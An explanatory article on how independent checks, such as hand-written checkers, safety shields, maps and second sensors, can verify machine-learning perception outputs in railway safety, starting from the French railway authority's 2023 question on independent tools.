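# Independent checks on machine-learning decisions in railways

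## What the French railway safety authority asked, and what "independent" can mean

Railway companies and manufacturers want to use machine learning for tasks such as reading trackside signals, detecting obstacles in front of a train and finding cracks in rails. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a program's numerical settings, called parameters, until its results match a large set of examples, so people do not have to write every rule the program follows. This works well for camera images, for which complete rules are very hard to write, but safety engineers cannot verify the resulting program's behaviour by reading it.

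In France this problem falls to the Établissement public de sécurité ferroviaire (EPSF), the national authority that authorises trains, fixed installations and railway operators. EPSF set out its first thoughts in *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note dated 23 October. Under requirement R4, people must have the skills and tools to examine a machine-learning subsystem's output critically, both when they analyse an event and when the subsystem helps them make a decision in service. EPSF therefore asks, in question Q4.3, whether people need "reliable tools that are independent of the subsystem" to judge its output and, if so, which useful tools exist for each kind of analysis.

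EPSF did not answer the question. In the foreword, the working group behind the note says that EPSF has no expertise in machine learning and that it hopes to start a discussion between machine-learning experts and railway safety experts. The note also doesn't define "independent", although much depends on what the word means.

### Why correct code is not enough

In *Machine learning algorithm in railway safety critical applications*, a paper for an October 2022 conference in Seville, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF note that fully automatic metros have run since the 1980s, in Kobe and Lille among other places. Those metros depend on special communication equipment on the train and along the track. Autonomous trains are meant to run on existing track without modifying it, so they have to read signals that engineers designed for human eyes, and machine learning is used for that task.

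Conventional railway software follows rules that people wrote. If the rules are complete and the code and its execution are correct, the result will be as expected, so an assessor can establish safety by verifying the rules. This does not work for machine learning, where the code can run perfectly and still give a wrong result, because the result also depends on parameters that no person chose. EPSF calls the trained program an "inference model"; a plainer name is "learned model". The learned subsystem is the part of the train or installation that contains this model, together with its pre-processing and hardware.

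EPSF explains the errors using the example of a model that recognises signals showing "clear". Among all the images a camera could take of signals, a real boundary separates the clear signals from the rest, but nobody knows exactly where it is. The model's learned boundary can differ from the real one for several reasons. The type of model may be unable to fit the real boundary closely enough. The training images may not represent everything the train will meet. Training may also settle on parameters that are better than similar ones but not the best available, a known risk with deep neural networks, the large layered models that engineers use for images. As with any software, hardware faults can also cause errors.

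A boundary that was good enough on the day of authorisation can also become inadequate later. Sensors age, the tint of the windscreen in front of a camera changes, or the railway introduces a new mounting for its signal lights, unlike any in the training images. EPSF counts an output as accurate only if it is correct and arrives soon enough for its use, so a correct "obstacle" output that arrives half a second too late to brake is an error.

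### Two uses and three situations

EPSF distinguishes two uses of a learned model. In the first, the output feeds a safety action without a person systematically looking at it beforehand. The standard example is a driverless train that interprets signals, whether the learned model makes the decision itself or passes its reading to conventional software that does. EPSF works out its requirements only for models that perceive, and leaves those that decide for later. In the second use, the output goes to a person who decides, as when a system analyses rails for early cracks and proposes maintenance.

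What the applicant must prove depends on how the model is used. If the model feeds a safety action, the applicant must establish a maximum probability for each wrong output that could create a hazard. EPSF speaks of expected rather than guaranteed accuracy when the model informs a person, and relies heavily on that person to catch errors. The person needs training in how the algorithm works and where it fails, outputs that make sense, another way to confirm or reject them, and reminders that the system can be wrong.

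EPSF acknowledges that this second arrangement does not help with defects the system fails to report. If the rail-inspection system misses a crack, the maintenance planner has no warning to question, so a tool that helps people question outputs is useless. Only a separate examination of the rail, carried out whether or not the learned subsystem has reported anything, could reveal the missed crack.

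The note is also slightly circular. For the use in which a model informs a person, EPSF assumes from the start that the person has means of judging the output independently of the subsystem, but later, in Q4.3, it asks whether such means are necessary. For that use, EPSF has already answered the first half of the question, at least for the hazards it has in mind, and only the choice of suitable tools remains open.

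The people who have to judge an output work under very different conditions, and EPSF separates three situations:

- In an in-depth study of an event, a specialist feedback or maintenance team tries to understand why the subsystem gave the result it did. The team can include someone who knows machine learning, has time to call on outside skills and tools, and can subcontract parts of the work. EPSF puts its own audits and the operators' routine monitoring under this heading too.
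- In an urgent check after an accident or incident, a team has to find out quickly whether the subsystem was involved and could pose a serious and imminent risk. If so, the railway would have to suspend every identical subsystem. The team need not explain the error. It has to say whether the algorithm is to blame or, at the very least, whether there is reason to suspect it.
- In service, an operator who uses the subsystem has to form a critical judgement of its output in a short time, with whatever skills and tools are at hand.

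EPSF does not define "short" in minutes or seconds, although the choice of tool may well depend on it. The operator's judgement applies only where a model informs a person. On a driverless train nobody is there to make that judgement, and people examine the output critically only afterwards, in an urgent check or an in-depth study. Both depend on recorded inputs and on being able to rerun the same version of the subsystem.

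The 2022 conference paper has only two time frames, analysis with time to spare and analysis without. The slides for the same talk, Boucault's (2022) *Machine learning algorithms in railway safety critical applications*, already show all three situations, with the labels "Time" and "Explainability" beside them.

### How the wording changed

The question also changed between the two documents. In 2022, Boucault and colleagues asked whether people need tools that are "safe and unrelated to machine learning algorithms". A year later, the tools had to be independent of the subsystem that contains the model. This changes which tools qualify. If another company trains a second learned model on its own data and runs it on its own computer, that model is independent of the subsystem, so it meets the 2023 criterion but not the 2022 one. A hand-written program that takes its image from the subsystem's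 own pre-processing meets the 2022 criterion because it has nothing to do with machine learning, but it is hardly independent of the subsystem.

In the French original, EPSF's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), the tools must be *sûrs*, which in this setting means "safe", but the English version has "reliable". Railway engineers treat safety and reliability as separate properties. A tool that often breaks down is still safe if it always signals the failure. Even a tool that almost never breaks down is unsafe if it occasionally confirms a wrong output without warning. The 2022 English paper used "safe", which is probably the better reading because a person relying on the tool could not detect a false confirmation.

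EPSF seems not to have revised the note since. In a document on its vision for railway safety and interoperability, drawn up in 2024 and promoted from 2025, EPSF lists explainability and auditability among the things that make data-processing tools effective, and wants people to remain in control of the process. It adds that identifying the variables behind a result is "less critical if the tool is highly reliable". That passage is about analysing safety data, so it does not amend R4. Applying it to equipment on a train would weaken R4, because proof of good performance could then replace a person's understanding.

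The strategy, innovation and regulatory sections of EPSF's *Rapport d'activité 2025* mention artificial intelligence only as a tool for EPSF's own staff. In one trial, a generative model answered questions about a European signalling regulation. EPSF concluded that only experts in the subject could use the model in its current form, partly because its answers sounded more certain than the subject justified. EPSF's planned policy paper for 2026 is about safety barriers in general. The 2023 wording therefore appears unchanged, though EPSF may have revised it elsewhere.

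### Four kinds of independence

A check can be independent of a learned model in at least four respects, and having one does not bring the others along.

A check can be independent of the model's parameters. A practical test is whether the check would still give the same answer about the same scene if the manufacturer retrained the model. A map of signal positions would pass this test. An explanation tool would fail it because it describes the model, showing which parts of an image or which internal features contributed to an output. This creates some tension within R4. EPSF wants each output to be "locally explicable", meaning that people can explain that one result as opposed to the model's general behaviour, and expects that this may take specific tools. Those tools analyse the model, but in Q4.3 EPSF asks about tools that are independent of it.

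A check can run different code from the model and still depend on the same sensors and inputs. If the windscreen distorts the colours in front of a camera, every program that reads that camera gets the distorted colours. Avoiding this requires data that arrive by another route, such as from another sensor, a map or a trackside device. Neither version of Q4.3 clearly requires a second source. In EPSF's diagrams the sensors are upstream of the learned subsystem, so on a literal reading a check could share the camera and still count as independent of the subsystem.

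A check can also be independent of machine learning as a technique, as requested in the 2022 wording. The usual example is a checker, a separate program that accepts or rejects the learned model's outputs using rules written by people. EPSF's example of the new signal mounting shows why this kind of independence is wanted. Two learned models from two suppliers, with separate cameras, may both fail on the new mounting if all their training images show the old design. Engineers call this a common failure, meaning that one cause defeats both the model and the check. Hand-written rules can also fail this way if the people who wrote them had only the old design in mind, but an assessor can read the rules and notice the gap.

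Finally, the check can come from a different organisation. People who work from the same specification are likely to repeat its mistakes. If it omits a rare signal aspect, that aspect will be missing from both the model's training data and the checker's rules. EPSF asks applicants to describe both their internal double-checking and the checking by an independent third party under EU Regulation 402/2013, the European rules on risk assessment for railways. This secures an outside assessor for the project, but not an outside tool for the operator or the investigator.

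In Q4.2, by contrast, EPSF asks whether the learned subsystem could itself safely establish that it is working within its operating domain, meaning the stated conditions of speed, light, weather and track for which it is authorised. A program that does this is a limit monitor. It may be very useful, but if it sits inside the subsystem and reads the same inputs, it has little independence of any kind.

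### Two meanings of "reference"

People discussing independent checks often call for a "reference system", a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is a measuring reference, a source that is more trustworthy than the learned model and gives the right answer for one particular decision. For example, if the signalling installation recorded that a signal was red at 14:32, an investigator can compare the model's reading with that record.

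The other meaning comes from Regulation 402/2013. According to EPSF, the regulation lets an applicant show that a risk is acceptable in one of three ways: by complying with recognised rules and standards, by comparing the new system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in the same conditions of use, or by assessing the risk explicitly. In the second option, the similar system is a reference in the sense of a precedent. It helps to decide whether a type of train may run, but not whether a particular output was right. It is also of limited help for learned models at present, because disruptive innovations usually have no similar system to be compared with. EPSF expects applicants who lack one to assess the risk explicitly.

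### Which errors endanger a train

Explicit assessment means deciding which errors count. In EPSF's simplified example, a camera films the track ahead and the learned subsystem classifies the view as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train carries on as before if the class is no obstacle and makes an emergency stop if it is human, animal, tree or rock. If the class is smoke, the train accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a train that stopped next to it.

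The example makes two basic terms concrete. A miss, or false negative, is an error in which something is there and the subsystem does not report it. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of something that is not there. With six classes there are also plain mix-ups, in which the subsystem sees something and gives it the wrong name. What each error leads to depends on the train's reaction:

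| Actual scene | Output: no obstacle (carry on) | Output: human, animal, tree or rock (emergency stop) | Output: smoke (accelerate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing there | Correct | False alarm, needless stop | False alarm, needless acceleration |
| Human, animal, tree or rock | Miss, risk of collision | Right reaction, even under the wrong name | Mix-up, collision at higher speed |
| Smoke from a fire | Miss, train passes the fire without accelerating | Mix-up, train may stop beside the fire | Correct |

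With six classes, the model can mistake one class for another in thirty ways. Twelve of these errors, such as taking a rock for a tree, stay within the group that triggers an emergency stop, so they do not change what the train does. Overall accuracy, the percentage of images the model classifies correctly, counts them the same as overlooking a person. EPSF therefore says that the safety case needs two figures: how accurately the subsystem recognises that there is no obstacle, and how accurately it recognises smoke. A check can also be useful without identifying every class. One that can establish only that something large is on the track covers the most obvious danger, but it could not tell a rock from smoke and might stop the train beside a fire.

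Regulation 402/2013 sets design targets for how rare dangerous failures must be in electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems. If a function's failure could plausibly and directly cause a catastrophic accident, one with many deaths, the applicant need not reduce the risk further once the probability of failure is down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running. For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in about 1,140 years. An applicant may use a less strict target by showing that it preserves the country's existing level of safety, which EPSF regards as the very minimum. Engineers often express such targets as safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. SIL 4, the strictest, corresponds to a tolerable failure rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour for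 a function.

These numbers are easy to misapply to a learned model because they are rates per hour for a function, while test results for image models are usually given as errors per image. A camera that takes ten pictures a second sends the model 36,000 an hour. Whether an error on one picture counts as a failure depends on how errors cluster and how many pictures the train needs before it acts.

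The learned model does not have to meet the target alone. EPSF wants the demonstration to cover the whole system, including any other data that the deciding software uses, so a check can help meet the target. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 10⁵ hours and a check misses one such error in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the strictest target, but the multiplication is valid only if the check works as well on the model's errors as it does elsewhere. If one in a hundred of those errors has a cause that also disables the check, the combined rate is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times too high, even if the check catches all the others.

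## The case for a simple checker outside the model

A check can help a learned model meet a safety target only if somebody can establish how good the check is. For engineers who favour hand-written checkers, their main advantage is that a short program that follows written rules can be assessed like other railway software, under standards such as EN 50128. If that program can block every dangerous output, safety depends on the program, so the learned model can be any size and does not have to be interpretable.

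The checker has to be short because verifying a program takes so much work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Its developers spent 25 to 30 person-years writing about 200,000 lines of proof. A neural network that reads images also lacks the exact specification that a proof needs.

### Simplex and the safety bag

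In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast sorter rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item, then reads through the result once to check the order. If the order is wrong or the fast sorter takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

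A sorting program's output is easy to check because anyone can see whether a list is in order. With an aircraft or a chemical plant, there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether a command could take the system outside the region in which a simple, verified controller can still keep it stable. It rejects any command that could and lets all others through, including poor ones.

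Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) developed this approach, called the Simplex architecture, in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* so that factories and defence systems could change their software while running. The usual protection at the time was to run identical copies on several computers and take a majority vote, which does not protect against design errors because every copy contains them. They demonstrated the architecture with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in service. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits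 that the simpler one can handle.

A safety bag is a similar device. Brini, Crubille and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of Safety Necessities for a Safety-Bag Component in Experimental Autonomous Vehicles*, describe it as an independent component that compares the vehicle's state with safety rules and then takes or disables actions. Railway signalling has used one for decades in ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking (a system that prevents trains from receiving conflicting routes). One channel of ELEKTRA works out the commands and the other checks them against safety rules. According to *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995), Alcatel Austria began developing it in 1985, the first installation entered service in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995.

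Railways already have a rule-based veto in the interlocking, which works with clean data, such as the position of a set of points or whether a section of track is occupied. A camera on a train instead produces pixels, which a person or software must interpret before any safety rule can apply.

### Certified control

Simplex does not solve this problem because its verified controller receives the same interpretation of the sensor data as the complex one. If a learned model classifies the track as empty when a rock is lying on it, the verified controller will calculate a movement that is safe only if the track is empty.

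Jackson and colleagues, who work on self-driving cars, considered giving the monitor its own, simpler perception but gave up the idea. They argue that such a monitor cannot be simple enough to verify, intervene only when there is danger, and also prevent accidents across a wide range of normal conditions. One example is a monitor that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances by laser reflections, in falling snow. If it brakes when 10% of the readings are too close, it will brake for snowflakes and can still miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. Raising the threshold to 90% makes the misses far worse. Filtering out the snow properly takes a complicated program, so the monitor is no longer easy to verify.

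In their alternative, certified control, the main controller gives the monitor a "certificate" for each action it proposes. The certificate contains the sensor readings that support the action and, where needed, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs its readings electronically, so the controller can select readings but cannot alter them. The monitor only has to check the certificate, which is much easier than interpreting the whole scene, just as checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it.

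For the lidar, the monitor checks that every reading in the certificate is at least a stopping distance away, that the readings reach all four edges of the path ahead, and that the gaps between them are small enough. Together these conditions rule out any obstacle within the stopping distance that is both wider and taller than the gaps. The controller may leave out readings from snowflakes, because the remaining readings still cover the path, but leaving out the readings from a real obstacle would create too large a gap.

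Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. They also altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered the cables out of the readings. The monitor accepted the certificate in the confetti test and rejected it when the cables were missing, even though the monitor contained no description of a branch.

The controller had 2,162 lines of code, almost 70 times as many as the monitor's 32. But 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, and the example contains no machine learning, so the ratio is less impressive than it looks. An assessor will care more about the monitor's 32 lines than about the ratio. The team proved those 32 lines correct by hand and used an automatic solver to check the geometrical argument for up to 100 readings.

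### A checker for railway signs

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applies certified control to railway signs used in shunting, the slow movement of trains in a yard. The work was part of KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying trains that use machine learning. The paper covers three German signs that look much alike, each a disc divided by a bar into two half-circles. The bar is level on Sh0, which means stop. It is slanted on Sh1 and upright on Wn7, both of which allow the train to pass. If the learned model misclassifies Sh0 as Sh1, the train may run past a stop sign.

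The check works as follows:

1. YOLOv8, a widely used neural network for finding objects in images, draws a box around a sign and names its class.
2. A small program packs the original image, the box and the class into a certificate.
3. The checker cuts out the part of the image inside the box, resizes it to 206 by 206 pixels and converts it to grey.
4. It traces the contours, or outlines, of the shapes in the picture and discards those that are too small or too large.
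5. It fits a straight line through each remaining contour and measures the angle between that line and the horizontal.
6. It looks for two contours that do not overlap and that have similar areas and similar angles. These should be the two half-circles.
7. It compares their angle with the one expected for the class that the network named: 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7. It accepts the detection if the difference is no more than 18 degrees and otherwise rejects it.

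With the tolerance, the accepted angles are 0 to 18 degrees for Sh0, 27 to 63 for Sh1 and 72 to 108 for Wn7. These ranges do not overlap, so the same pair of half-circles cannot pass as two different signs. The whole check takes about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 8 milliseconds for the network.

The checker is independent in that its rules involve no machine learning and would not change if the network were retrained. But it still depends on the camera, and it only looks inside the box that the network has drawn. Unlike the lidar monitor, it also does some perception of its own, because it has to find the contours. It finds them with OpenCV, a large public library of image-processing programs, so an assessor would have to verify those routines too or have someone rewrite them. Roßbach and Leuschel say their Python version is an unverified prototype.

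Still, people can read the rules and find mistakes in them. As printed, the size rules compare the area of a contour with the height and width of the picture. In a picture of 206 by 206 pixels, only shapes with an area of about 21 to 62 pixels would pass, which is far too small for half of a sign. The program presumably doesn't follow the rules as printed. A reader can spot this mistake in a few minutes, but nobody could find a comparable one by reading the 25.9 million parameters of the largest network in the test.

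No public railway dataset covered these signs, so Roßbach and Leuschel made their own labelled images to test the checker. They took a small number of sign images, varied them with blur, noise and changes of size and brightness, and pasted one to four at a time onto views from train cabs. This gave them 28,283 images with 43,638 signs. They ran three sizes of YOLOv8 on the images, with and without the checker.

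| Network | False alarms without checker | False alarms with checker | Correct detections without checker | Correct detections with checker | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 | 15% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 | 15% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 | 10% |

The checker, a few rules about shapes and angles, removed all but 5 of 14,086 false alarms. It also removed between a tenth and a seventh of the correct detections. Even without the checker, the networks missed 39% to 48% of the signs in these images, and the checker could not recover any of those because it only examines what the networks detect.

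The published figures do not separate the three signs, although some errors are more dangerous than others. A false Sh1 can send a train past a stop sign, and losing a correct Sh0 can cause an accident. A false Sh0 or the loss of a correct Sh1 only stops or delays the train. The totals therefore do not show how much safer the checker made the system, or whether it made it safer at all.

One of the five surviving false alarms also shows the limits of verification. The image met every rule for Sh0 but did not show that sign, so even a correct program would have accepted it. Verification can establish that the program applies the rules, but only tests and expert judgement can settle whether the rules describe the sign well enough. Roßbach and Leuschel note that an angle tolerance below 8 degrees would have excluded this image, but stricter tolerances also reject more real signs.

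### Safety shields around the checker

A year later, the same group put the checker into a simulated yard. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) combines it with a formal model of the track, points, signals, obstacles and the steering system that decides how far the train may move. The model is written in B, a mathematical language that railway engineers have used for over 25 years to specify software and prove it correct. The group had earlier verified the steering system on the assumption that perception never fails. The simulation replaced that assumption with the outputs of a real perception network.

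The formal model also contains a safety shield, a set of conditions that blocks unsafe actions by the steering system. The shield compares the network's output with a map of the yard. It ignores any signal that the network reports where the map has none, and it stops the train in front of any mapped signal that the network does not report. The shield can therefore catch some missed signals, while the checker deals with a different error by rejecting detections that do not look right.

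At each step, the simulation picked a random video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals. It passed the image to the network and, if there was one, to the checker. Then there was a 25% chance that something in the yard changed, such as a signal; otherwise, the train moved forward. Gruteser and colleagues ran each arrangement 500 times.

| Arrangement | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) | False detections passed on | Correct detections passed on |
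|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | none |
| Checker, except on stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | none |
| Checker on all signals | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Shield, and checker except on stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Shield, and checker on all signals | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

The perfect scores at the top are worthless because in those runs the train stopped at the first false stop signal and stayed there. At the bottom, adding the full checker to the shield surprisingly cut the share of safe runs from 82.8% to 63.0%, a difference far too large to be chance in 500 runs.

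Gruteser and colleagues traced this to a sequence of events. The network correctly reads a signal that permits movement, and the steering system records the permission. The signal then changes back to stop. The network may read that correctly too, but the checker wrongly rejects the reading, so the steering system keeps the old permission. The shield does not intervene, because a signal has already been detected at that place, and the train runs past the stop signal.

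They also found that the checker rejected more correct stop signals than expected, though they do not trace this to a particular rule. One of the rules printed in 2023 may be part of the cause. It requires the angles of the two half-circles to agree to within 20% of the angle itself. At 45 degrees this allows a difference of 9 degrees, but on a level sign, where the angle is close to zero, it allows almost none, so half-circles at 2 and 3 degrees would fail. If the program follows the printed rule, it is strictest on the level sign, which it should reject least readily.

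When the checker skipped stop signals, the share of safe runs went back to 80.4%, which with 500 runs is statistically indistinguishable from the shield alone. About 21,000 false detections also came back, so nearly all false detections must have been false stop signals. In this simulation, the checker mainly kept the train moving. It did little to prevent dangerous movements, because the network rarely detected a proceed signal that wasn't there.

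The percentages are weak evidence about a real yard, because the images came at random from videos of one track, the network was weak, and the signals may have changed more often than real ones do. But the design fault also applies to a real yard. A veto in Simplex hands control to something safe, whereas rejecting a detection in this simulation only deleted it, and deleting a stop signal is dangerous. A checker should therefore be able to veto only the outputs that let the train do more, such as "proceed" or "track clear", and the train should fall back to the more cautious action whenever the checker rejects one.

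### Which outputs rules can check

A hand-written checker suits signs because a rulebook fixes their shape and every copy is meant to look the same. A person in a dark coat or a fallen tree has no standard outline, so a list of rules for recognizing one would have too many exceptions to be practical. Other machine-learning outputs in railways fall between these two cases.

| Output | What a rule can test | What it leaves open |
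|---|---|---|
| Shunting sign | Shape, number and angle of the parts | Whether the sign applies to this track |
| Light signal | Colour, position and permitted combination of the lamps | Glare, a tinted windscreen, and whether the signal applies to this track |
| Speed and braking | Whether the train can still stop in the distance available | Wrong values for speed, distance or grip |
| Track clear | Whether distance readings cover the path without large gaps | Thin or low objects, and anything beyond the sensor's range |
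| Human, animal, tree or rock | Rough size and position | What the object is |
| Smoke | Very little, as smoke has no fixed shape or edge | Nearly everything |

The entry about the right track is easy to overlook. A yard has many parallel tracks, and a flawless image of the neighbouring track's sign would pass every rule about shape and angle. Roßbach and Leuschel deliberately did not test the selection of the relevant signal. A checker would need a map or another source of position data to tell which track a sign belongs to.

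For obstacles, the lidar experiment suggests a way around the missing design. A checker doesn't need a description of a tree if the controller has to prove that the path is empty. This is better than checking detections, because a model that misses an obstacle must still provide evidence that the track is clear. But the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, very thin object that falls between the lidar readings.

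Stopping distance is the greater problem on a railway. A train braking at a steady 0.7 metres per second squared stops in about 34 metres from 25 km/h, a plausible shunting speed, but needs about 1,400 metres from 160 km/h. Lidar beams a tenth of a degree apart are 6 centimetres apart at 34 metres, close enough to detect a person. At 1,400 metres they are about 2.5 metres apart and could miss a person entirely. Even if the sensor had unlimited range, curves and cuttings would hide much of the path. A free-track check of this kind looks feasible in a yard but hardly possible on a fast main line with current sensors.

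Smoke poses a different problem. If a checker rejects "smoke" in EPSF's example, neither accelerating nor stopping is clearly the cautious choice. Jackson and colleagues concede that their approach is harder to defend when the safety intervention is itself risky.

### Train protection as an outer limit

Defenders of simple checkers can argue that railways already have a very good one in automatic train protection, which supervises a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver does not. *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) discusses the European Train Control System (ETCS) under this heading. ETCS sends the train limits on how far and how fast it may go, and onboard equipment continuously calculates whether the train can still stop in time.

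The core calculation is school physics. A train braking at a constant rate b can stop within a distance d only if its speed is at most √(2bd). With 400 metres left and braking of 0.7 metres per second squared, the limit is about 24 metres per second, or 85 km/h. Real systems add margins for gradients, reaction times and measurement errors, but the rule remains short and readable, and none of its inputs has to come from a learned model. On a line with full protection, the protection system will therefore still brake the train if a camera system misreads a red signal as green.

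This reply is correct within limits, and not every misread signal needs the strictest safety target. But the reply is weakest where camera systems are most useful. A train that receives its permitted distance continuously by radio hardly needs to read signals. On lines where trains do not receive this information, there may be nothing else to catch the model's mistakes. The reply is stronger for lines with intermittent protection, such as the French KVB system, where the driver, or a camera in the driver's place, still reads the signals, but beacons at certain points on the track give the train an independent limit.

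In shunting, train protection usually enforces a low maximum speed but does not supervise every sign, so a misread Sh0 could still lead to a low-speed collision. On any line, train protection enforces only the speed limits and stopping points held in the signalling system. It will let a train run at full permitted speed towards a person or a fallen tree, because its data does not include them.

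## The case for a second source of information

If a learned model overlooks a tree on the track, neither train protection nor a checker that reviews the model's detections will reveal the miss, and an operator has no output to question. The miss can be found only if another source also indicates whether that stretch of track is clear. This is the main argument for a second source, which can be another sensor, a map, a trackside device or another model, as long as it does not use the first model's output.

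Designers can weaken the argument by requiring positive evidence that the track is clear, as Jackson and colleagues did with their lidar certificate. *A Review of Vision-Based On-Board Obstacle Detection and Distance Estimation in Railways* (Ristić-Durrant, Franke and Michels, 2021) describes some older programs that work on a similar principle. They follow the two rails through a camera image and treat the track as clear only up to the point where they can no longer detect them. A tree across the track interrupts the lines of the rails, but a person standing between the rails may not, and darkness or snow can hide the rails.

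The second source also has to cover the whole track, whether or not the learned model has found anything. One shunting system in the same review uses a camera program to detect objects and a radar to measure their distance. If the system uses the radar only on objects the camera program has found, the radar can correct a wrong distance but cannot reveal a missed object.

Merging the data too early causes a similar problem. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which combines the raw data of several sensors before interpreting them, from late fusion, which interprets each sensor's data separately. Early fusion may well detect more, but it gives a single answer, so there is no second one to compare it with.

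### What each source can confirm

A sensor on the train can prevent a collision only if its range is longer than the train's stopping distance. The last column below gives the highest speed from which a train could stop within the range, assuming steady braking at 0.7 metres per second squared and no delay before the brakes act.

| Source | What it can confirm or refute | Main gaps | Range | Highest speed |
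|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo cameras | Position and size of an object | Darkness, fog | About 80 m | 38 km/h |
| Lidar | Whether something solid is on the track | Heavy rain, snow, small distant objects | 250–500 m | 67–95 km/h |
| Thermal camera | People and animals, also at night | Hot weather, objects as cold as their surroundings | About 400 m in one test | 85 km/h |
| Long-range camera | Type of object, signal aspect | Darkness, tunnels, fog | 500–600 m | 95–104 km/h |
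| Radar | Presence, distance and speed of larger objects | Small objects, objects close together | Hundreds of metres | Depends on the model |
| Level-crossing detector | Whether the crossing is occupied | The rest of the line | One fixed place | Any, if the warning arrives early enough |
| Map and train position | Whether a signal should be there | Signal aspect, anything that moves | The mapped line | Any |
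| Video reviewed by a person | What was visible | Whatever the camera could not record | That of the camera | None, as the review comes afterwards |

Lidar is attractive as a second source because it can detect an object without having to recognise it. According to *Robust LiDAR-Based Train Detection via Point Cloud Segmentation for Railway Safety*, industrial trackside systems usually build a template from several scans of the empty scene in clear weather, then compare new scans with it. Such a system needs no learned model, so it would meet both the 2022 and the 2023 wording of EPSF's question.

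On a moving train, the background changes constantly, and the braking distance can exceed the range of lidar. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) puts that range at 250 to 500 metres and the braking distance of trains at up to 1,000 metres. According to *Rail-BEV*, distant objects return fewer laser readings, which are hard to separate from those of the masts, vegetation and platform edges along the line.

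Radar works in fog, dust and darkness, but its picture is coarse. Yan and Bengtsson warn that it can overlook rocks and even children. It can also merge two people standing close together into one object, though this matters little if the only question is whether the track is occupied.

Level crossings have had detectors for decades. A wire loop under the crossing responds to metal in almost any weather, so it can reveal a car that the learned model has missed. It does not respond to pedestrians, so the lack of a signal does not show that the crossing is empty. Lidar can detect both, down to a certain size. Yan and Bengtsson cite a commercial lidar system designed for objects larger than a cubic metre and an improved method that detects objects as small as 10 litres, about the size of a bucket. Unlike a sensor on the train, a trackside detector can also warn the train long before the crossing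 comes into view.

Maps are useful for things that stay in one place. The safety shield of Gruteser and colleagues used a map to stop the train in front of any mapped signal that the network did not detect. In *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) published a laser scan of part of a German test centre, with about 384 million points. They suggest that such a scan could serve as a digital map or imitate a driver's knowledge of the route, but they did not test it as a check on a model.

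A map's usefulness depends on how accurately the train knows its own position. Balises, transponders fixed between the rails, give an exact position when the train passes over them, but the train has to estimate its position in between. Satellite positioning works continuously except in tunnels, but an error of a few metres can place the train on the neighbouring track, where the map lists different signals. Neither method can detect an obstacle. The map also does not show whether a signal was red, so an investigator needs the record of the signalling installation to establish that.

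After an event, a person can also watch the forward-facing video. This check involves no machine learning and needs no list of obstacle types, so it is often the easiest way to discover that the subsystem missed something visible. If the video comes from the subsystem's own camera, however, any glare or dirt on the windscreen affects the person's view as well as the model's input.

### A thermal camera on a Serbian line

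Few published systems come with measurements from a real railway. *Deep Learning-Driven Pose Extraction and Spatiotemporal Refinement for Human Detection* (Pavlović, Ćirić and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does, a thermal-camera system tested on the Niš–Prokuplje line. The camera was fixed between the rails, 1.5 metres above the ground, and filmed volunteers on and beside the track. One neural network finds people in the image and another finds the track. The program then uses geometry to determine whether each person is between the rails.

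It also uses the track to estimate distance. The rails are always 1.435 metres apart, so the narrower the track looks at a person's feet, the farther away the person is. At 370 metres the track is about 25 pixels wide, so a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about 15 metres. The system detected three people from about 400 metres away as they walked towards it. The average distance error was 6% to 10% at the three long-range points the team analysed, between 250 and 370 metres, and usually smaller below 200 metres. The long-range estimates were too short, which is safer for a braking decision than estimates that are too long.

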